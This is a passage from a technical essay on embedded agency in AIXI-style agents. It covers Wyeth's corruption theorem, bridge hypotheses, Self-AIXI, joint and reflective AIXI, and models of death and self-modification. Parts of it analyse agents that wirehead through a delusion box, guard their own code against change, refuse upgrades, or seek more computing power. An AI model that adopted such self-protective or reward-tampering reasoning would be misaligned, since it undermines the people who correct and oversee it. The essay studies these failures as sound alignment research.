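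Wyeth thinks people may resemble the recomputing agent more than the armchair agent. A person sees their hand grasp a cup and hears themselves speak. They may remember only these percepts and reconstruct the decisions behind them afterwards. Wyeth acknowledges that this argument is far from rigorous.

### Electrodes and a red light

For example, a robot can move its left or right arm, and a camera shows it which arm moved. Moving the left arm earns a reward of 1, and moving the right earns nothing. While a red light is on, electrodes in the robot's processor swap left and right.

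The armchair agent chooses left under the red light, but the right arm moves. Its history records "right" as the action, followed by an image of the right arm moving and a reward of 0. Every hypothesis about a normal world predicts this, so the agent has no reason to revise its beliefs about the world. The next time the light comes on, it still expects a reward of 1 for choosing left. After a hundred such trials without reward, its expectation is unchanged.

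The recomputing agent calculates that it chose left, but the camera shows that the right arm moved. After this one trial, it discards the hypothesis that the arms always obey. Two of the remaining hypotheses are "swap", under which the red light reverses every choice, and "random outcome", under which either arm may move with probability 1/2. Each trial doubles the odds in favor of "swap", because "swap" gives probability 1 to what happens and "random outcome" gives it 1/2. After ten trials, the odds have shifted toward "swap" by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Even if the program for "swap" is nine bits longer, it is still favored by two to one. The agent will then choose right whenever the light is on, and earn 1 each time.

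The cleaning robot can also use what it has learned to choose which room to enter. Suppose cleaning a contaminated room gives a reward of 5 if the robot behaves properly and 0 if the radiation scrambles its actions, and cleaning a safe room gives 3. The armchair agent plans to behave properly, so it picks the contaminated room every time. After a few failed visits, the recomputing agent values that room at close to 0 and goes to the safe one. It has accounted for how a physical event will alter its later actions, which Bensinger thought AIXI could never do.

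### The theorem

Wyeth's theorem makes this general. Let $a_t$ be the action that the policy selects at step $t$ and $a'_t$ the action that the machine carries out. The corruption function

$$f(a'_t\mid a'_{<t}\,a_t,\,e_{<t})$$

gives the probability of carrying out $a'_t$ when the policy has selected $a_t$. It may depend on the earlier percepts $e_{<t}$ and on the actions carried out earlier, $a'_{<t}$. In the example with the red light, $f$ gives probability 1 to the opposite arm when the light is on and to the chosen arm when it is off.

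Let $\mu$ be the environment, which responds to the actions carried out. Wyeth defines a second environment, $\mu_f$, which receives the selected actions, corrupts them according to $f$, and then responds as $\mu$ would:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}\,a_i,\,e_{<i})$$

The left side is the probability of the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$, given the selected actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The sum runs over all the actions the machine might have carried out instead. Wyeth compares this case to a friend in another room who hacks into the game and changes some of the player's moves. To the player, the interference is just part of how the game works.

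The theorem compares two situations. In one, the recomputing agent acts in $\mu$ while $f$ corrupts its actions. In the other, AIXI acts in $\mu_f$ without any interference. Wyeth proves that every sequence of percepts has the same probability in both. Rewards are part of the percepts, so the expected total reward is the same too:

$$V^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}_{\mu}=V^{\pi}_{\mu_f}$$

Here $V$ is the expected reward of the policy in its superscript in the environment in its subscript, $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the recomputing agent's policy, and $f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}$ is that policy with its actions corrupted.

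The proof starts with the probability of a history in the corrupted case, which is $\mu$'s probability for the percepts, given the actions carried out, times the probability of carrying out each of those actions. The probability of carrying out an action is a sum over all the actions that the agent might have selected. Because the recomputing agent's selection depends only on the percepts, only the term for $a^*_i$ is nonzero. The probability of the history is therefore $\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})$ times a product of factors $f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}\,a^*_i,\,e_{<i})$. Summing this over all the actions that the machine might have carried out gives $\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a^*_{1:t})$, by definition. The actions $a^*_1$ to $a^*_t$ are the ones that AIXI selects in $\mu_f$ when it receives those percepts.

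The proof fails for the armchair agent at the step that leaves only one term, because the agent's selections also depend on the corrupted actions in its history.

The proof doesn't depend on AIXI being intelligent. Wyeth points out that a version of the theorem holds for any deterministic policy, so a foolish policy would do as badly under corruption as it does in $\mu_f$. The result is useful because if $\mu$ and $f$ are both computable, $\mu_f$ is one of AIXI's hypotheses, and AIXI can learn about the corruption as it learns about anything else. The anonymous specialist had claimed much the same ten years earlier, assuming that AIXI would still take itself to have chosen $a_1$ after the wrong arm moved. That assumption holds for the recomputing agent but not for the armchair agent, so the specialist and Bensinger may have had different agents in mind, as Hutter and Wyeth did.

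### Learning from mild tampering

Wyeth uses the theorem to propose training AIXI before the engineers give it powerful actuators. During training, AIXI learns about the outside world and can tamper with its hardware in ways that do no lasting harm. The camera or a mirror shows it what its body does, so in each episode it can compare the action it chose with the action its body carried out. Because the tampering works through the laws of physics, the simplest explanation of many such pairs of actions is that the same physics governs the chip. Once AIXI has a program for the physics of the room, adding the chip should take few extra bits. The resulting hypothesis also covers changes the engineers never tried, such as crushing the chip.

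Xia's plan for mild tampering relied on rewards and punishments, which would mainly have taught AIXI what the trainers disapproved of. In Wyeth's scheme, the evidence comes from the robot's own movements, and AIXI can predict a danger that the engineers haven't recognised. The scheme also answers the complaint that AIXI gives hypotheses no credit for predicting its own actions, because AIXI does give them credit for predicting the camera image, which shows the action.

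One objection is that AIXI could decide it is only a passive observer whose choices never make any difference, because the physics of the chip produces every action whether or not anyone interferes. *AIXI and Existential Despair* predicted a similar outcome. Wyeth replies that the agent "believes it has free will exactly when it has free will." No program can simulate AIXI exactly, so Wyeth argues that physics would be a poor guide to what an undisturbed AIXI does. A hypothesis on which its choices take effect predicts those actions with certainty. If the passive hypothesis gave each action a probability of 0.9, its weight relative to the other hypothesis would fall by a factor of about 38,000 in a hundred steps. While the electrodes are on, the passive hypothesis predicts better.

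This reply is less convincing for a machine that people could build. A long enough program could simulate an ordinary chip perfectly, so the passive hypothesis need not predict any worse than the one that takes AIXI's choices as input. It might also be shorter, since it needs no extra code for feeding those choices into the simulated world. AIXItl's time limit would exclude such a simulation, but only incidentally, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

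### Limits of the result

The training has to come first, because without it the recomputing agent, like any other AIXI before its first modification, gives the hypothesis about the chip only its prior weight. The tampering also has to be temporary, because after a permanent change to the agent's program, the agent that could have compared its choices with its movements no longer exists.

The definition of $f$ also limits the kinds of tampering that the theorem covers. It assumes that the policy selects an action correctly and that something then alters the result. The agent must also remember its percepts correctly and be able to repeat its old calculations without error, so the theorem does not cover an electrode that disturbs the stored percepts or the recomputation itself. This limit matters more for learning afterwards and less for decisions made in advance, when an agent that is still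 intact can represent a ruined processor as an $f$ that ignores the selected action.

If $f$ is not computable, $\mu_f$ may not be among AIXI's hypotheses, and AIXI is not guaranteed to learn about the corruption. AlexMennen's objection still applies here, since replacing one uncomputable agent with another is a corruption of this kind. For physical damage to a chip, requiring $f$ to be computable seems harmless.

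Wyeth stresses that his argument is well supported only for a very good approximation of AIXI. A weaker one will make choices that it later recognises as mistakes. Suppose a robot gets a faster processor. When it recalculates its old decisions, some come out differently, although nobody was tampering with it when it made them. It would count these differences as corruption. It might then notice that corruption became rarer after the new processor arrived, and seek more computing power for that reason. Wyeth considers this possible under some methods of approximation, but he has not been able to prove it, because the calculations might not stabilise. A reader suggested that such an agent could foresee a loss of computing power more easily than a large gain, and Wyeth agreed that the question is open.

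### Whether the false belief matters

The recomputing agent believes that its choices come from outside the world and that the world overrides some of them, according to rules that happen to match the physics of its own chip. It never comes to believe that its choices depend on its hardware. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, calls AIXI a "decoupled Bayesian agent" because it has beliefs only about the environment. The term fits the recomputing agent equally well.

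The error is harmless for many decisions. AIXI compares actions by the rewards it expects, so two theories that predict the same percepts after every sequence of actions lead to the same choices. In the same way, people who believed in souls could still learn that a blow to the head impairs judgment and choose to wear a helmet, so Hutter's remark about them is partly right.

Hardened AIXI, despite its false belief, handles one kind of tampering better than a rival with a more accurate belief. The rival, which Wyeth designed later, predicts its own actions along with its percepts. If something always swaps $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the rival wants $a_1$, it selects $a_1$ and gets $a_2$. Hardened AIXI learns to select $a_2$, and so gets $a_1$. Wyeth finds the rival's behavior reasonable because he thinks a decision theory should tell an agent which action it wants to take if it has control. But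 in the example with the red light, the rival would earn nothing while the light was on.

Wyeth expects results of this kind to be common. In the introduction to his essay series *AIXI Agent foundations*, he predicts that many of the limits people have informally attributed to AIXI can be repaired within its own theory or do not arise in practice. His 2025 paper with Hutter grew out of a similar doubt. Before their work together, he had looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent and had not found one.

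The false belief does put the agent at a disadvantage when it has to reason from general facts about machines. Wyeth suspects that hardened AIXI can learn about its place in the world only through the effects of interference, and perhaps could not conclude that it is part of the universe merely from seeing that computers exist. He is not certain, and he cannot think of a case where this limitation would do harm. One possible case is a robot that nobody has tampered with, which watches a cosmic ray ruin the chip in an identical robot beside it. If it saw itself as the same type of machine, it would buy a shield at once. Hardened AIXI would have no strong reason to, unless engineers had already shown it that its own movements depend on a similar chip.

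## The view that the agent's code must be part of the world it models

Hardened AIXI learns little from its neighbour's ruined chip because it treats its choices as inputs to the world rather than as outputs of a chip in the world. Other researchers would change the model so that the agent also has hypotheses about its own computation. Some of their proposals include only the agent's actions in the modelled world. Others add its code, and the most radical also has the modelled world run that code.

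### Bridge hypotheses

Near the end of *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia asks Rob for an alternative more specific than "Let's be more naturalistic." Rob proposes bridge hypotheses, which are beliefs about which physical states go with which of the agent's own experiences or computations, such as "the voltage on wire 7 is high exactly when I choose to move my left arm." The agent can revise these beliefs as evidence comes in. AIXI instead has what Rob calls a bridge axiom, a fixed rule that identifies its percepts with whatever a program prints. AIXI cannot doubt this rule, even when it is unsure which program is right.

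AIXI looks for the simplest program that would print its percepts, whereas Rob's agent would look for the simplest lawful world that contains something like itself. If such an agent had good evidence that its choices were voltages in a certain chip, it could work out from physics what heat does to the chip, even before it had ever overheated, and use the bridge to translate the result into effects on its later choices.

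AIXI can already link physical states to its percepts. One of its programs can simulate a room, find the camera in it and print the camera's readings, and evidence can support or refute that link. But AIXI has no such link from the chip it runs on to its choices.

Nobody has yet turned the proposal into an algorithm. When Xia objects that Rob has not shown that simple worlds plus simple bridges would work any better, Rob calls this a completely reasonable worry. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger also thinks it risky to draw a permanent line between physical hypotheses and bridge hypotheses, since designers might penalise complexity in one kind too lightly. If the penalty for complicated bridges were too small, an agent could make almost any world fit its data. He also worries that a scheme that suits one kind of brain could fail to predict what the brain would experience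 after its visual cortex expanded onto new hardware, which is one of the changes that bridge hypotheses are supposed to help an agent foresee.

### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), departs from AIXI only slightly. It keeps a weighted mixture of possible environments, $\xi$, and adds a second mixture, $\zeta$, of policies that it might be running. Each percept updates the first mixture and each action updates the second. The agent then picks

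$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the discounted reward that it expects if it takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. Unlike AIXI, it takes a maximum only at the present step and predicts the rest of its actions.

A robot running AIXI that has overheated twenty times and pressed the wrong button each time learns nothing from the presses themselves. In Self-AIXI, the presses are evidence for policies that press the wrong button whenever the thermometer reads high. The weight of such a policy, relative to one that presses at random, grows by a factor of $2^{20}$, about a million. The robot then expects to choose badly when it is hot, so it has a reason to pay for a fan.

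Catt and colleagues developed Self-AIXI to replace AIXI's exhaustive planning with learning, not to deal with damage. They prove that its expected performance approaches AIXI's under certain conditions. One is that the agent's own policy is among the policies it considers. Another restricts how the agent behaves off-policy, and they conjecture that this condition holds. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two. The theorem assumes that every action comes from the rule above, so it does not apply to a robot with a faulty processor.

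Hibbard's earlier paper *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* proposed agents that learn models of how they calculate future values, as a way to stop agents from corrupting the source of their rewards.

Wyeth and Hutter point out that Self-AIXI assumes its policy and its environment are independent, so the prior weight of each policy-environment pair is the product of their separate weights. Percepts therefore never change the weights of the policies, and actions never change the weights of the environments. The robot can learn from its own record that it presses the wrong button when hot, but seeing a neighbour's ruined chip does not raise its estimate of the chance that its own policy would break down in the same way.

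### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter drop the independence assumption in a variant that they call joint AIXI. It treats actions and percepts as a single sequence, $a_1e_1a_2e_2$ and so on, and each hypothesis has to predict all of it. To predict a percept, the agent uses

$$\xi_U(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_i w_i(h_{<t}a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, $\nu_i$ is a hypothesis, and $w_i$ is its current weight. The weight now depends on the agent's actions, including the one it has just taken. Unlike in AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight if it explains why the hot robot pressed the wrong button. A single physical theory could also gain support from both robots' records.

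However, joint AIXI, like AIXI, is not among its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat the actions as if an adversary had picked them, and ask what the agent can still learn. In their test environment, the percept is a single bit that repeats the action. They prove that for some sequences of actions the joint distribution never converges on this rule, because the probability it gives the correct percept keeps dropping below some fixed level less than 1. AIXI's mixture avoids this failure because one of its programs copies its input and keeps its weight whatever the actions are.

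Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities that the joint distribution gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. The normalised version divides each probability by their sum, so 0.3 and 0.5 would become 0.375 and 0.625. With this change, the probability of the correct percept approaches 1 in every deterministic environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but nobody has settled the question.

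The negative result is limited because no computer program could generate the harmful action sequences. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it behaves well in reasonable environments. They note that researchers had usually assumed without proof that it would fail.

A more serious weakness for the present question is that joint AIXI can predict its own actions but does not use those predictions when it plans. Like AIXI, it looks for the best action at every later step. Suppose that in the earlier example of the ray and the shield, joint AIXI is nearly certain that the ray would leave it pressing the worthless button. To evaluate going without the shield, it considers pressing 1 after the hit and updates on that press. The damaged program never presses 1, so the update rules out damage and leaves only worlds in which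 the chip survived. Going without the shield again seems to be worth about 10, compared with 9 for using the shield.

### Reflective AIXI

Joint AIXI's learning problem would be easier if one of its hypotheses were true. For that, the set of hypotheses must include the agent that uses them. This requirement leads to paradoxes for ordinary programs, since a program could predict its own output and then print something else.

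Researchers at MIRI avoided this problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. A typical question is whether a program will print 1 with a probability above one half. A program could query the oracle about itself and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite yes or no would be wrong, so the oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability. The program then prints 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

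Reflective AIXI considers all programs that have access to a reflective oracle, and it is itself such a program. A program with this oracle can exactly describe a slightly altered AIXI, such as one whose planning horizon a technician has shortened. This removes AlexMennen's objection that no program could do so. The agent still needs to give that hypothesis enough weight before the technician arrives, and the oracle doesn't help with this.

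Wyeth and Hutter rate reflective AIXI highly, mainly because at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. A computer can produce a series of approximations that converges to this oracle, though nobody can tell how close the series is at any given point. The oracle also fills a gap in the theory of Self-AIXI, which needed a set of policies that includes Self-AIXI's own policy. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues construct such a set in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), a paper mainly about players who learn to predict one another.

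Wyeth and Hutter's main reservation is that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an agent repeatedly improves its own ability to make improvements. For example, an agent that can already compute everything its theory requires gains nothing from a faster processor, so the theory cannot explain when a slower agent should buy one.

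### Beliefs about whole universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Hutter co-wrote with a team mostly from Google, combines joint prediction with hypotheses that include the agent. Each hypothesis, called a universe, is a rule that gives the probabilities of the agent's actions and percepts. The team proves that if the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions of its actions and percepts converge to the truth. To get a suitable set of universes, they use either reflective oracles or a new construction called the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

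The paper also shows that the simplicity weighting itself links an agent to its surroundings. A universe whose parts share code has a shorter description than one whose parts don't. Informally, if $K$ is the length of the shortest description, the strength of the link is

$$S\approx K(\pi)+K(\nu)-K(\lambda)+\text{constant}$$

for a universe $\lambda$ made up of a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$. Suppose the robot's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, and its surroundings, which include an identical robot, take 5,000. A universe that describes the shared program only once takes about 5,000 bits instead of 6,000. This saving of 1,000 bits strongly favours universes in which the two robots are the same kind of machine. The paper uses such links to explain cooperation between similar agents, but the same reasoning should apply to damage. If a ray ruins the neighbour's chip, the robot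 can expect a ray to do the same to its own.

Whether the agent acts on this expectation depends on how it plans. The paper's ideal planner ignores the agent's predictions of its own actions, as joint AIXI does. The paper also describes a one-step planner, which picks the present action and predicts all the later ones. If this planner is nearly certain of the damage in the ray example, it values going without the shield at about 1 and buying it at about 9, so it buys the shield. A two-step planner is worse at foreseeing the damage in this example because it picks the second press itself. It picks 1, which the damaged program would never press, so its calculation excludes the damage hypothesis and it values going without the shield at about 10 again.

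Treating actions as evidence has another drawback. An agent can start out believing that any departure from its present policy would be a sign that it lives in a universe with low rewards. It then never departs from the policy, so it never finds out that the belief is false. An agent that believed this about upgrades, for example, would refuse all of them. The team proves that for any deterministic policy and environment, some prior beliefs of this kind make the policy look optimal.

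The paper leaves open how an agent could safely modify its own decision algorithm or goals. Its ideal agents are also uncomputable and have to consider universes that no computer could simulate. A practical version's hypotheses would probably not include the true universe, so the convergence theorem would not apply.

### Code that the world can rewrite

In the models described so far, the agent's program has no explicit place in the world, so a change to it shows up only as a change in the agent's actions. Orseau and Ring had already gone further in the first of their two 2011 papers, where the agent could modify its own code and the environment could read that code. Such an agent was mortal, in the sense that it could change its code so much that it no longer pursued its original utility.

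In the second paper, Ring and Orseau also let the environment write the code. Each action includes a proposal for the agent's next program, and the environment returns the program that will actually run. The two may differ, for instance because a technician has stepped in. Without its time indices, the value of an action is

$$v(h,a)=\sum_{o,c}\rho(o,c\mid ha)\,\bigl[w\,u(h')+v(h',c(h'))\bigr]$$

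where $\rho$ gives the agent's probabilities for the observation $o$ and the new program $c$, and $h'$ is the history after both arrive. The weight $w$ and the utility $u$ work as before. The important change is at the end. Where AIXI would maximize over the next action, this agent uses $c(h')$, the action that the new program will choose. If the ray leaves behind a program that always presses 0, the formula gives a value of 1 for going without the shield and 9 for buying it. Because the agent judges the results by its present utility function, it is a realistic agent, which in the view of Everitt and colleagues makes the possibility of self-modification harmless.

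To use the formula, the agent must know what any possible program would do next. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent's code is inside the world but is run by an infinitely fast device outside it.

### The agent that guards its code

Ring and Orseau then ask how various agents would behave if they could also control their own percepts. They imagine a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent and alters the agent's percepts using a program the agent supplies. A reward-seeking agent will set the box to report the highest reward, 1, at every step. If it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, it will certainly start using the box once it assigns a probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$ to the box's existence. For an average reward of 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

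An agent with a permanent reward of 1 has nothing more to gain from the outside world, but it can still lose its code. Ring and Orseau compare this agent with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 as long as its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. In their special case, only two programs can ever run, the original agent and a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to report 0. They also assume that the agent can use the box without losing information about the true reward. The reward is then 1 exactly when the original code is in place, so a reward-seeking agent that knows its environment behaves like the survival agent. Ring and Orseau suggest that reward-seeking agents in the real world would do the same under reasonable circumstances.

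The argument for the special case is sound, but it depends on there being only two programs. If someone offered each agent a faster version of its code that would also keep the box at 1, the survival agent would refuse, because its utility depends on the exact code. The reward-seeking agent would not object, and would prefer the faster version if it were better at fending off threats. In general, a reward-seeking agent protects its future control of the reward, which may or may not involve protecting its code.

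Being able to foresee changes to its code can also stop an agent from learning. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever it takes action 0, and then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it will not find out if the deletions have stopped.

### Space-time embedded intelligence

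Orseau and Ring's 2012 paper starts with a "space-embedded" agent. Its code and memory are in the environment, which can modify either, but an outside device still runs the code. Such an agent could predict that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code. Orseau and Ring say that AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the new version is better, cannot do this. Their claim is too strong for AIXI, since Wyeth's recomputing agent can learn how interference alters its actions. Orseau and Ring concede that outsiders could submit new code to a Gödel machine along with a proof that it was an improvement, but they regard this as a restricted form of modification.

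The second step removes the outside device, so that the environment itself computes the agent. The agent is now a string of bits, and the value of a sequence of such strings is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the agent's string at step $t$, $\rho$ gives the probability of each possible next string, $u$ is the utility and $\gamma_t$ is the discount. The formula contains no actions and no maximum. At the start, the programmers pick the initial string with the highest value among those up to a certain length. In Orseau and Ring's account, this is the only genuine choice, because the environment computes everything the agent does afterwards.

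The agent's tape is now one of the environment's own work tapes, so the model covers every change to the substrate. The model needs no separate limit on computing time, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. If an engineer overclocks the processor, for example, the agent's faster thinking is part of what $\rho$ predicts.

Orseau and Ring illustrate the model with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The programmers set up a small square of cells as the agent. The utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern in the square, the agent's "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, which may require the square to detect and avoid gliders. The heart may also drift away from its original cells, and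 the boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid may disappear.

If the agent's code is part of the world, no agent can be best in every environment. For any agent, some environment reads its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent 1. A Cartesian environment can't do this because it has no access to the agent's code.

Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they object that it makes too few assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence. The objection is strong because the formula ranks initial programs by their results without describing how a good one would reason. If the programmers knew the world well enough, the top-ranked program could be a fixed list of moves, like the short program with which Soares won his Precommitment game. The foresight would be in the programmers' $\rho$, and the agent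 they write need not have any of its own.

### Trusting a future version

Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that uses a similar model to choose its next version. Unlike AIXI, an agent that sees its future versions as part of the environment needs a reason to believe they will behave well.

Their agent has a default action and a component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion comes with a formal proof that it is at least as good as the default, and the agent adopts it only if the proof is valid. Rewriting its code is an action like any other. If action $a$ leaves the agent with a new policy $\pi'$, its expected utility after observation $o$ is

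$$EU(o,a)=P'(*)\,EU'_{*}+\sum_{o'}P'(o')\,EU'(o',\pi'(o'))$$

The sum is over the possible next observations $o'$, and $\pi'(o')$ is the action the new policy takes after observing $o'$. The first term covers the case, which has probability $P'(*)$, where the boundary between agent and environment breaks down and what happens can no longer be described in terms of observations and actions.

Suppose the new version also acts on proofs. To approve it, the agent has to rely on the principle that whatever the new version proves is true. If both versions use the same formal theory, that theory has to prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that, and an inconsistent theory also proves that disastrous rewrites are safe. Without the principle, the agent can't justify even an obviously harmless rewrite. This is called the Löbian obstacle,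 after the logician Martin Löb.

Fallenstein and Soares show the danger of an agent trusting its future versions too much. In their example, the agent's only goal is that someone presses a button at some point. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed anyway, so it concludes that waiting is safe. Each later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

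They discuss two partial solutions. The agent can use a stack of theories, each of which trusts only the one below, but if it starts seven levels up, it can justify only seven rewrites. A better construction uses an endless sequence of theories, each of which trusts the next one on a limited class of statements, such as "up to time $t$, the AI does not destroy the world." With this sequence, the agent can justify any number of rewrites.

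Fallenstein and Soares admit that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect similar problems in other frameworks. A system that used probabilities instead of proofs had almost the same button problem.

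## How this differs from failing to foresee death

The equation that Fallenstein and Soares use for an agent choosing its next version has one term for a new policy taking over and another for observations and actions breaking down altogether. Discussions of Cartesian agents often conflate these two events, because their best-known example can involve either. Bensinger imagines engineers who build AIXI, reward it for scientific discoveries, and are so pleased with the results that they let it design its own experiments, one of which is to drop an anvil on itself.

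In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia asks what the agent would expect to see next. Rob guesses that an agent that has always lived in a laboratory would probably expect to keep seeing it. If grit has sometimes blurred its camera, he adds, the agent might expect a clearer view once the anvil has knocked the lens out of the way.

These would be mistakes about whether percepts continue. But suppose the anvil only damages the processor. The percepts do continue, and the agent's mistake is about who will be choosing while they do. Both mistakes can be located in the value of an action $a$ after a history $h$, written here without discounting:

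$$v(ha)=\sum_{e}\rho(e\mid ha)\,\Bigl[r(e)+\max_{a'}v(hae\,a')\Bigr]$$

Here $e$ is the next percept, $r(e)$ is its reward and $\rho$ gives the percept's probability. An agent that cannot foresee death uses probabilities that add up to 1 when they should add up to less. If the agent cannot foresee modification, the error is that the formula takes a maximum over actions instead of using the action the modified program would choose.

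Remedies for the first mistake change the probabilities but not the maximum. They could compensate for the second mistake only by giving more weight to worlds that ignore the agent's later choices, as the successor hypotheses do. The worlds needed to account for a damaged processor differ from those needed for a destroyed one.

### Ways to make the agent expect an end

Xia first points out that AIXI ignores all rewards after its last cycle, which she considers practically the same as being dead. Rob replies that the programmer fixes that cycle in advance, and an anvil can fall before then. Xia then proposes deleting every hypothesis in which good rewards continue after percepts that signal imminent death. The programmer would then have to list every sequence of camera pixels that might come just before a death. She also suggests starting AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return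 there if its body is destroyed. Rob thinks AIXI would either come to fear harmless things too or eventually test the fear and find it false.

Her next proposal is more principled. The hypotheses are programs that normally print 0s and 1s. She would add a 2 to stand for death and delete every program that prints anything other than 2s after the first 2. Alternatively, she would admit programs that halt. Rob objects that a program which explains the agent's past and then halts needs an extra instruction that no past percept supports, so there will always be a shorter program that keeps going. If the extra instruction takes ten bits, the halting program has about a thousandth of the other's weight. Rob compares this to someone who keeps getting burned and cut in implausible ways while making toast, but who would hardly conclude that the next attempt will end the universe.

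In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger also objects that a halting program describes everything coming to an end, rather than a world that goes on without the agent.

A permanent zero reward looks more promising, because it needs no new symbol. Xia notes that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor should give some weight to 2 followed by zeros forever. Rob concedes this, but doubts that an agent's experiences before it jumps off a cliff will form such a neat series. In the agent's past, every run of zeros has eventually been followed by a 1.

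Another commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* pointed out that standard AIXI already considers histories that end, because some of its programs loop forever without printing anything more. Rob's claim that AIXI implicitly knows it cannot die is therefore too strong, but this doesn't affect his argument that AIXI gives too little weight to hypotheses in which its history ends.

Suppose, though, that one of these remedies works perfectly, and consider again the robot with ten presses left that can buy a shield for 1. If a ray would destroy the processor after the first press, the robot now foresees this. It values going without the shield at 1 and buying it at 9, so it buys the shield. If the ray would instead leave the processor running a program that always presses the worthless button, nothing halts and no 2 appears. The remedy then makes no difference, and the robot still doesn't buy the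 shield.

### Missing probability as the chance of death

The looping programs have a visible effect on AIXI's probabilities. Suppose that three quarters of its weight is on programs that print another percept after the anvil falls, and a quarter is on programs that print nothing more. The probabilities of all possible next percepts then add up to only 3/4. Mathematicians call an assignment of probabilities that can fall short in this way a semimeasure. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step:

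$$L(ha)=1-\sum_e\rho(e\mid ha)$$

In the example, $L$ is 1/4. The interpretation is natural because a policy responds to histories that end in a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again.

A small environment shows how this affects choices. It comes from Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, who call it "perilous". Action 1 pays 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the payment arrives. A reward in cycle $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$ of its face value. Always choosing 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which comes to 1. An agent that always chooses 2 has a chance of only $2^{-t}$ of receiving the payment in cycle $t$, so that policy is worth

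$$2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\cdots\right)=\tfrac23$$

The agent prefers the safe policy, although nothing in its formula stands for death.

Martin and colleagues prove that for such an agent the end of its percepts has the same value as a "death-state", in which it receives one fixed percept forever with a reward of 0. Whether the agent avoids or seeks death therefore depends on where zero lies on its reward scale. If the designer subtracts 3 from every reward in the perilous environment, action 1 gives a reward of −2 and action 2 gives −1. The safe policy is now worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent takes the risk. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are non-negative and some alternative is worth more than 0. If all rewards are negative, it seeks certain death.

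They tentatively suggest using this as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of continuing to improve itself. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a hazard. The tripwire would also depend on the agent destroying itself completely, since a failed attempt could leave a damaged machine running and making choices the agent never predicted.

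### What survival teaches

Suppose the true chance of death is 10% per cycle, and AIXI initially gives equal weight to this environment and to one that is safe but otherwise identical. Each cycle it survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment by 0.9. After 20 cycles it favours the safe environment by about 8 to 1, and after 50 by nearly 200 to 1. Only its own death could have shifted the odds the other way, and it cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually takes falls towards zero as long as it survives.

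This growing confidence need not extend to actions AIXI has never tried. If the only danger is a cliff and AIXI never jumps, it receives the same percepts whether or not the fall would kill it, so it keeps its original suspicion that the fall would be deadly.

A modification that the agent survives can leave evidence. If a processor scrambles one choice in ten and then recovers, Wyeth's hardened AIXI, which recomputes its past choices, would estimate the chance of scrambling at near 10% instead of letting the estimate fall towards zero. The agent can therefore learn from mild tampering, but it can't learn about a complete end to percepts in this way, because that has no mild version.

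### Missing probability as ignorance

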